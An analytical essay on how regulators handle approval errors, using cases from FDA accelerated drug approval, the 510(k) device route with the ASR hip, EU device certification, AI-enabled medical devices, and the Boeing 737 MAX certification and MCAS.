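Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) covers 291 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2025. Companies had confirmed a benefit in 60%, 14% had ended in withdrawal and 26% were unresolved, so about one in five resolved cases ended in withdrawal. Cancer drugs dominate these figures. Among 50 products for other conditions, companies had confirmed a benefit in 38% and withdrawn 6%, leaving more than half unresolved, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. Many unresolved cases are recent. *30+ Years of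 Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme, counted 110 unresolved cases at the end of 2024. The FDA had granted 79% of those approvals within the previous five years.

The FDA can count a cancer drug's accelerated approval as verified without evidence that patients live longer, because a company can sometimes confirm one surrogate measure with another, such as the time before a tumour grows. Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. The FDA counts 57% as verified, but only 30% had evidence that patients live longer. For another 37%, the effect on survival was unknown.

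Withdrawal is also ambiguous evidence about whether a drug worked. Ronnebaum found published reasons for 37 withdrawals. In 27% of them, the company had never run the confirmatory trial, so some of those drugs may have worked.

The benefits of early access are large but uneven. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. A few drugs, such as Merck's Keytruda, did far more than the average. Merck says accelerated approval brought Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

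Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the inspector general found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 had trials past their original completion dates, four of them by more than five years. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval are behind schedule or overdue. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo.

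Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, is the worst case. The FDA approved it in 2011, and its confirmatory trial failed in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal and the withdrawal took another 30 months. Since late 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and to withdraw a drug by a faster procedure. The maker of the myeloma drug Pepaxto, the next company to contest a withdrawal, lost in seven months.

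Most companies agree to withdraw an approval when the FDA asks, and the FDA now asks more often. It withdrew six accelerated approvals in cancer between 1999 and 2021, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 since. In September 2026 it withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a trial found no gain in survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Doctors had been able to prescribe it for that use for six years.

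Abolishing accelerated approval would not necessarily make the FDA stricter. The agency also grants full approval to some cancer drugs on surrogate measures alone, and the accelerated approval programme does not then require the company to run a confirmatory trial. Researchers quoted in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* object that this removes a safety net, and want the FDA to use accelerated approval more.

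### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, received the most disputed accelerated approval. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 patients. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

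Later data changed the result of one of the two trials, EMERGE. Patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, the high-dose patients declined slightly faster than those on placebo. Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received the full high dose for long enough, but the FDA's own statisticians were not persuaded.

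In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug works. Ten of the eleven members voted no and the other was uncertain. FDA officials had told the committee that they were not treating amyloid as a surrogate. Seven months later the agency did use amyloid as a surrogate and approved the drug, judging that clearing plaque was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

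A useful drug with an 80% chance of passing each trial passes exactly one of two about 32% of the time, and a useless drug does so about 5% of the time. If we count only passes and failures, a split result therefore favours the drug by more than six to one. But ENGAGE failed by a wide margin. If we use the size of each result, the two trials together favour a useless drug by about four to one over one as strong as a conventional trial is designed to detect. They favour a weaker drug, with less than half that effect, over a useless one, but only by about four to one. If one in ten Alzheimer's drugs works, which is generous given their history, four-to-one evidence in a drug's favour raises the chance that it works to about 30%.

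A 30% chance might still justify approval. In 2021 doctors had nothing that slowed Alzheimer's, so a false rejection would have done serious harm. Nobody seriously disputed that aducanumab removes amyloid plaque. When the FDA asked the committee whether Biogen had strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease, five members said yes, six were uncertain and none said no. Amyloid has turned out to be a better surrogate than many critics expected. Two other antibodies that clear it, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed patients' decline by roughly a quarter in large trials, and the FDA gave them full approval in 2023 and 2024.

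Those results came too late to justify the 2021 decision, and they do not show that aducanumab itself works. A surrogate is useful when nobody has yet measured the outcome that matters. Biogen had already measured it in more than 3,000 patients, with contradictory results. The FDA then approved the drug based on its effect on plaque, a weaker test than the one it had not passed. The drug also had risks. About a third of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, though most had no symptoms.

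The way the FDA reached its decision made matters worse. Two House committees, in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), criticised the agency for working too closely with Biogen. *Congressional Report Exposes Flaws in Alzheimer's Drug Approval, Demands Reform* describes at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and the company in a year. Reviewers who have helped build the case for a drug are badly placed to judge it, although some contact is useful because companies need advice on how to design trials.

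The HHS inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals and found comparable problems in only two others, Makena and a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The auditors had chosen ten of the 24 because people they interviewed had raised concerns, so the overall rate is probably lower than three in 24. They recommended that the FDA specify which applications must go to an internal council for advice. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any change.

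Medicare, which insures most older Americans, did more than the regulator to limit the use of aducanumab. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and Medicare restricted its coverage largely to patients in trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would drop the drug (AJMC, 2025). It also ended the confirmatory trial, so we may never know whether this was a false approval.

### Faster reviews in 2025 and 2026

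In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced "national priority vouchers" for selected drugs. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss.

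The FDA said that the drugs had to meet the same standards as any others. RAPS's *Former OND head criticizes CNPV program* reported that Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". A drug could also qualify by being affordable or made in the United States, though neither has much to do with how much patients lose by waiting for it or how easy its evidence is to judge. Critics suspected that the FDA was favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by cutting prices.

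Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. McGovern writes that career scientists are again setting the timetable for the remaining applications.

It is too early to tell whether these reviews have caused more false approvals. Serious side effects can take years to appear, and twelve drugs is a small sample. Even if none of them ever had a severe safety problem, the true rate for such reviews could still be as high as 22%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That is above Carpenter's corrected figure of 15% for drugs approved near the deadline.

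### What makes a fast approval dangerous

Deadlines do not have to make reviews worse. The 1992 law brought money as well as deadlines, and an agency with twice as many reviewers can finish sooner without checking less. If deadlines get shorter and the staff does not grow, reviewers have to leave some analyses unchecked, and they become less able to tell which drugs should be approved. The FDA has recently been moving toward that situation. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after a mass exodus in 2025.

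Lower discriminating power increases both errors. Take the earlier example in which 5% of applicants are dangerous and a false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection. If d falls from 3 to 2, the share of dangerous applicants approved rises from 10% to 25%, and the share of safe ones refused rises from 4% to 9%, even with the best possible threshold in each case. A 30-day limit on reviewing an AI model would also increase both errors if the evaluators needed longer to run their tests.

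The harm from a mistaken provisional approval depends on how long the approval lasts. Makena stayed on the market for twelve years. If a useless drug harms patients at a steady rate, removing it after two years instead of twelve prevents five-sixths of the harm. Expecting quick removal justifies a laxer threshold, because it reduces the harm of a false approval relative to that of a false rejection. If nobody revokes a mistaken provisional approval, it does as much harm as a mistaken permanent one, and it rests on weaker evidence.

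Regulators with the legal power to withdraw a drug may still find it hard to do so once patients want it. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won accelerated approval in 2023. Its confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the FDA gave it full approval for patients who could still walk and extended provisional approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded in 2025 that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA relented for children who could still walk. Stopping shipments could not help patients who had already been treated, because doctors cannot remove a gene therapy once they have given it.

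## Medical devices: approval by resemblance to an earlier product

Unlike a gene therapy, a faulty hip implant can be removed, but the patient needs another operation. Even so, the FDA allows many implants onto the market on much weaker evidence than it requires for a drug. Often the manufacturer has to show only that its device resembles one already on sale.

### Two routes to market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps in class II and pacemakers in class III. The maker of a class III device normally needs premarket approval, which resembles drug approval and requires clinical data showing that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

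Class II devices usually take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The FDA clears the new device if the two are "substantially equivalent", meaning that they have the same intended use and that any differences in technology raise no new questions about safety. Laboratory tests and a description are often enough to show this. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and the chain can run back to products sold before 1976 that nobody had to test.

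The route exists because most new devices are small changes to old ones, and a company that reshapes the handle of a surgical clamp should not need a clinical trial. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the route as right for most devices and estimates that 98% of those the FDA reviews go through it. The FDA's 1986 memo *Premarket Notification Review Program* explains that interpreting equivalence too narrowly imposes the burden of premarket approval on devices that don't need it, while interpreting it too broadly lets devices with new risks reach patients without adequate control.

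From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 applications for class I and II devices, according to government figures in Kramer and colleagues' *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* (2012). A rate that high could mean that most applicants made small changes to safe products, or that the FDA cleared applications with little scrutiny.

### The ASR hip

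In most artificial hips, a metal or ceramic ball turns in a plastic socket. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made both parts of its ASR hip from a cobalt-chromium alloy. Designers hoped metal-on-metal hips would wear more slowly. But the ASR shed tiny metal particles that could inflame the tissue around the joint, and many patients needed a revision, an operation to replace the implant.

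Metal-on-metal hip implants were in class III, so they should have gone through premarket approval. But the 1976 law let some class III devices use the 510(k) route until the FDA wrote rules for them, and at the end of 2012 the agency still had not done so for 19 types.

The FDA cleared the first ASR hip system for American patients in August 2005. DePuy's application, summarized in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, contained no clinical data. DePuy named two other metal-on-metal hips and a set of heads and connecting sleeves as predicates, and argued that the designs, materials and uses were similar. It then used the first ASR as a predicate for its next version, the ASR 300. In July 2008 the FDA cleared a larger version, the ASR XL, again without clinical data.

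Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades to three metal hips from before 1976. The makers had discontinued all three long before the ASR XL, because these hips needed revision much more often than others. They could still serve as predicates, since a device withdrawn by its maker remains eligible unless the FDA or a court has acted against it. The ASR XL's surface, metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of some predicate, but no earlier device had combined them (RAPS, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers*, 2013).

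Small steps like these are almost impossible to test one at a time. A study in *The Lancet*, summarised by RAPS, found that the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2% for each extra millimetre of head size. The first ASR's heads came in steps of two millimetres, so each step would raise the failure rate by about 4%. If 3% of hips need revision within five years, a trial would need more than 300,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one step.

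The smallest head in the 2005 application measured 39 millimetres and the largest in the 2008 application measured 63. If the same relation holds over that range, the failure rate rises by about 60%, and a trial could detect the difference with about 1,800 patients in each arm. A regulator who compares each device only with the one before it can therefore approve every step and still approve a much worse product in the end. Comparing the new device with a well-tested one from several steps earlier makes the difference far easier to see.

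Head size explains only part of the ASR's record, because other large metal hips lasted longer. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. A trial with only about 110 patients in each arm could have detected a difference that large, although it would have had to follow them for five years. Ordinary hip implants already worked well, so patients would have lost little from the wait or from a false rejection. The FDA therefore had good reason to set a strict threshold.

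Warning signs about the ASR hip appeared before its last clearance. The Australian joint registry had reported high revision rates since 2007, according to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received one, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to run follow-up studies (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). It did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements until 2016.

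### Which devices get recalled

One faulty hip implant cannot show whether the 510(k) route is generally too lax. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) covered all 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in its highest risk category, for faults that could cause death or serious harm. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Another 8 had been exempt from review, and the rest were counterfeit or fell outside these groups. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen concluded that the system needed reform.

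The FDA and an industry group replied that only a tiny fraction of 510(k) devices was ever recalled, according to Claims Journal's *Recalled Medical Devices Got Quicker Review* (2011). Their reply points to the study's main weakness, which is that far more devices take the 510(k) route, so it could produce most of the recalls even if its devices were safer than the others.

Comparing recall rates requires dividing each route's recalls by its number of devices. Shapiro estimates that 98% of reviewed devices take the 510(k) route, which had 80 high-risk recalls. If the other 2% go through premarket approval, which had 21, then premarket approval had about 13 times as many high-risk recalls per device, although one might conclude the opposite from the study's headline figure.

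Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) did this calculation properly in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* by following every device from its own approval date.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices authorised, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled for any reason by the end of 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled in the highest risk category | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

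Devices cleared through the 510(k) route made up 93% of those with a high-risk recall, yet a device with premarket approval was about seven times as likely to have one as a 510(k) device. The share shows which route most dangerous devices came through, but the rate is more useful for judging how risky a single device is.

Small changes can also accumulate under premarket approval, the stricter route, because manufacturers can change approved class III devices through "supplements", often without new clinical data. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin defibrillator wire that tended to fracture, reached the market as a supplement. Recall rates also depend on whether supplements are counted as separate devices. Dubin and colleagues counted a device and all its supplements as one product. An earlier study that found 510(k) devices twice as likely to have a high-risk recall reported nearly 6,000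 devices with premarket approval, and had probably counted supplements separately.

Even with a correct recall rate, we could not tell whether the 510(k) route causes harm. Devices go through premarket approval because they are dangerous when they fail, so we would expect more serious recalls among them even if the review were excellent. A fair test would randomly assign similar devices to the two routes, which no regulator has done.

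Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Diana Zuckerman noted in her written statement to a Senate committee (2011) that the FDA had placed none of the 158 hip, knee and ankle recalls of those years in its highest category. The FDA also put the ASR XL recall in the middle category, so a count of highest-category recalls would have left out even the ASR.

Zuckerman also objected that the industry's recall rate, below 1%, included devices that were never sold and others too new to have failed yet. The second objection is reasonable, but Dubin's figures account for time on the market and still show only a 0.9% chance of a high-risk recall for a 510(k) device after nine years. Zuckerman's argument about classification is stronger. The FDA had treated glucose test strips as a moderate risk, but it put the recall of Abbott's inaccurate strips in its most serious class because a wrong reading could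 kill. If a failure could foreseeably be fatal, the agency should have considered that before clearing the device.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to review the 510(k) route. In July 2011 the institute recommended replacing it. The institute argued that comparing a new device with an older one cannot show that the new device is safe if nobody has shown that the older one is. It did not claim that most 510(k) devices were dangerous, and accepted that years of use gave some confidence in them. It did not design a replacement, but advised the FDA to gather the information needed to build one.

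Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency should keep the route and improve it, though he wanted to close one gap. According to RAPS, he complained in 2012 that the law made the agency clear devices that cited an eligible predicate, even if the predicate's maker had withdrawn it. Later FDA draft guidance recommended four practices for choosing better predicates but left the legal standard unchanged.

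The institute's logic is hard to fault, but the FDA had a practical reason to resist. It was clearing about 2,800 devices a year by 510(k) and granting about 31 original premarket approvals. Moving even a tenth of the 510(k) devices to premarket approval, the stricter route, would have increased that workload tenfold. Europe soon ran into this problem when it raised its requirements faster than it could examine products.

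### Europe's private certifiers

European governments leave most device checks to private companies called notified bodies. A manufacturer chooses one and pays it to examine the product file and the factory. With a certificate, it can sell the device throughout the European Union. (Aviation regulators go further and delegate many checks to the manufacturer itself.)

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) evaded this system by filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company and regularly inspected its factory, but it announced its visits in advance, so staff could hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the implants.

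Critics blamed certifiers' dependence on fees from the companies they inspect. Those fees do create a conflict of interest, but a government inspector who read the same files and announced visits in advance would probably have missed the fraud too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the certifiers, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, although they had to act on signs of trouble.

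The EU adopted the stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021. It requires surprise inspections and stronger clinical evidence, and it makes approval by resemblance much harder for implants. A manufacturer that relies on a competitor's device for its evidence now needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical file, and few competitors have any reason to sign one.

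Existing devices also needed new certificates, even if doctors had used them for years. By October 2022 notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates under the new rules, while more than 20,000 old ones were due to expire by May 2024. At that pace, replacing all the old certificates would have taken more than a decade. Some manufacturers planned to drop products with small markets, and children's heart specialists warned that they were losing catheters they relied on. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others.

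Without the postponement, thousands of devices would have left the market because nobody had examined them in time. Most of these removals would have been false rejections, since the devices had long records of use. The postponement prevented this by extending approvals based on the old, weaker checks, including any false approvals.

### AI-enabled devices

Software that reads medical scans or heart traces now goes through the same American system. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 FDA authorisations up to June 2026, including a record 335 in 2025. Three-quarters were in radiology. The 510(k) route accounted for 96%, and only 21 authorisations came through premarket approval.

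A new kind of device has no predicate, so the FDA has a third route, De Novo, for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA judges such a device on its own evidence, and later devices can then use it as a predicate. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo authorisations for AI devices created product categories in which the FDA later granted 181 clearances through 510(k). The quality of the first review therefore matters for many later products. Other researchers have traced many AI devices to predicates that contained no AI.

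Few of these products have undergone a trial that measured whether patients did better. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices. Only 2% of those studies were randomised, and most used existing data. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. Their search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it could miss trials run after clearance. Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. For software that removes noise from a scan, a test of image quality may be enough.

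Two studies tested whether devices without clinical testing are recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled. After adjusting for the type of company, the specialty and the period of clearance, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance. Many of the devices were new, so there had been less time for late recalls, but recalls still came early in an estimate that accounts for this, with 3.4% of devices recalled in the first year and 8.2% within five years.

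Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices from much the same FDA list. Companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But devices that combine software with hardware were recalled about six times as often as software alone. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was far larger than the gap between them. Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, but these data are too limited to establish whether it does.

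Recalls are an even worse guide to harm for AI than for hip implants. A patient with a failing implant feels pain, and a registry records the operation, but if software misses slightly more tumours on one hospital's scanner, the errors may go unnoticed. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system that failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis. Researchers found this only by comparing its alerts with patients' records.

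### Approving updates in advance

Developers of AI devices want to retrain them as new data arrive, and a fresh application for every update would be slow. However, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* found that software changes were a notable cause of recalls. Since December 2024, final FDA guidance has described how a company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan specifies the changes the company may make, their risks and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit new uses or unlimited retraining.

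Such plans could repeat the problem of the hip implants if each update is compared only with the previous version. If an update only has to come within two percentage points of the version before it, ten updates can reduce the share of cases detected from 90% to 70% without any of them failing. The plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, guards against this. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a retrained version must meet the same fixed accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data were not used in training. For subgroups of patients, however, the retrained version is compared with the previous one, so performance for a small group could still decline gradually.

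Fixed targets work for Fibresolve because it has one narrow task and doctors agree on what counts as a correct answer. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no single measure of accuracy, so it is tempting to compare it with an earlier model, as evaluators do with frontier models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking how it should assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

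## The Boeing 737 MAX: approval of a system the regulator did not understand

Aircraft makers, like medical device makers, can build on an earlier approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX by amending the existing certificate. By March 2019, two of the new aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading set off flight control software that the FAA's certification engineers did not examine in detail until after the first crash.

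### Type certificates and delegation

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the FAA's safety regulations. The manufacturer and the agency agree on which regulations apply and how the company will show that the design complies with each one, for instance by calculation, simulator test or flight test. Someone must then check the evidence and make a finding of compliance. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the factory built it to the approved design.

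When a company modifies an existing design, the FAA reviews the changes and whatever they affect. The rest can stay under older regulations, so parts of the MAX had to meet only 1967 standards. After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that this way of reviewing modified designs worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effect.

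The FAA delegates some of its findings to qualified private people, as American law allows. At Boeing, these people are company employees who are supposed to judge their employer's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's delegation unit had about 1,500 staff. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and could assign two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

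Most aviation authorities delegate work to manufacturers, which employ far more specialists than any regulator. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation had also coexisted with a strong safety record, with about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years. An engineer who knows an aircraft well can be better than an outsider at telling a safe design from a dangerous one, but only if the engineer is free to report what they find and someone at the agency can understand it.

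### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

The angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The FAA requires a test in which the plane makes a tight, high-speed turn. When pilots of the MAX pulled back on the control column during this turn, they felt it slacken, but the regulations require a smooth feel. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting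 the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, a combination airline passengers almost never experience. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without a high g-force. This meant that a false angle-of-attack reading alone could trigger the system.

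MCAS used only one of the MAX's two sensors on each flight. The sensors stick out from either side of the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The MAX version lacked the safeguards of an earlier MCAS that Boeing had built for an Air Force tanker. The earlier version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the column.

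### Four seconds

Regulators demand more reliability from systems whose failure would do more harm. Under FAA guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS below catastrophic, as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in rare, extreme manoeuvres. These ratings made it possible to certify the system with one sensor.

The probability of a hazardous failure must be below one in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the extreme part of its flight range at the time. MCAS itself could therefore fail up to a thousand times more often than the limit and still comply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not standard practice. Both crashes happened soon after take-off, in the ordinary part of the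 flight range.

The ratings also relied on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct. At that rate, the original version would have reached its limit in about two seconds, before the pilot had to do anything. The redesigned version could keep moving the stabiliser for nine seconds, so the safety case now depended on the pilot responding.

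The international reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second figure, and the three-second part of it dated from the 1960s. NASA had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the fault. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years, but the House committee found no sign that the company ever told the FAA.

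Boeing's analysis also did not cover everything that a bad sensor would do. A false angle reading shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, and the crew must make sense of all this while the nose is dropping. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had identified this failure during development but had relied on engineering judgement instead of analysing it. Boeing had also assumed that repeated activations of the system were no worse than one.

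### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, pilots of a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia struggled with MCAS after a mechanic fitted a badly calibrated sensor. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not that they had cut the power. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators blamed the design and the lack of information about MCAS, as well as mistakes by maintenance staff and the crew.

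On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the FAA had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian final report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the aircraft, particularly its speed, but the procedure meant to make the MAX safe had still failed the first time a crew needed it.

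### What the FAA knew before approval

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. A Boeing employee who worked as one of the FAA's delegates approved the plan.

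Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the House committee that its staff had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and described it as new, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. This is partly true. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set training requirements did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change.

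On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

The FAA originally planned to approve the main MCAS safety documents itself. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the document's approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected another because some information needed correcting, while giving Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. Two months later it certified the aircraft. The FAA and Boeing had prepared 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. This part of the approval was a formality because no FAA engineer was in a position to refuse it.

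### The decision after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had to decide whether the MAX should keep flying. In effect it was approving the aircraft a second time, and it now knew that a bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down. On 7 November 2018 it issued a directive that ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS. Boeing began to redesign the software.

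In early December, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The House committee gives that lifetime as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft in response. An FAA representative replied that the agency had known from the start that the aircraft was unsafe, and that such analyses often exaggerate the danger (Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*).

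The estimate covers decades of flying without a fix, but the FAA expected one by July 2019, and only a few hundred MAX aircraft were in service. If we spread the 15.4 accidents evenly over aircraft and years, the chance of another crash before July was about 2%, or roughly four expected deaths. The Transportation Department values preventing a death at about $10 million, so the expected harm was around $40 million. Leaving nearly 400 new jets idle for seven months would have cost airlines many times more, so letting the MAX fly was defensible on the FAA's own figures.

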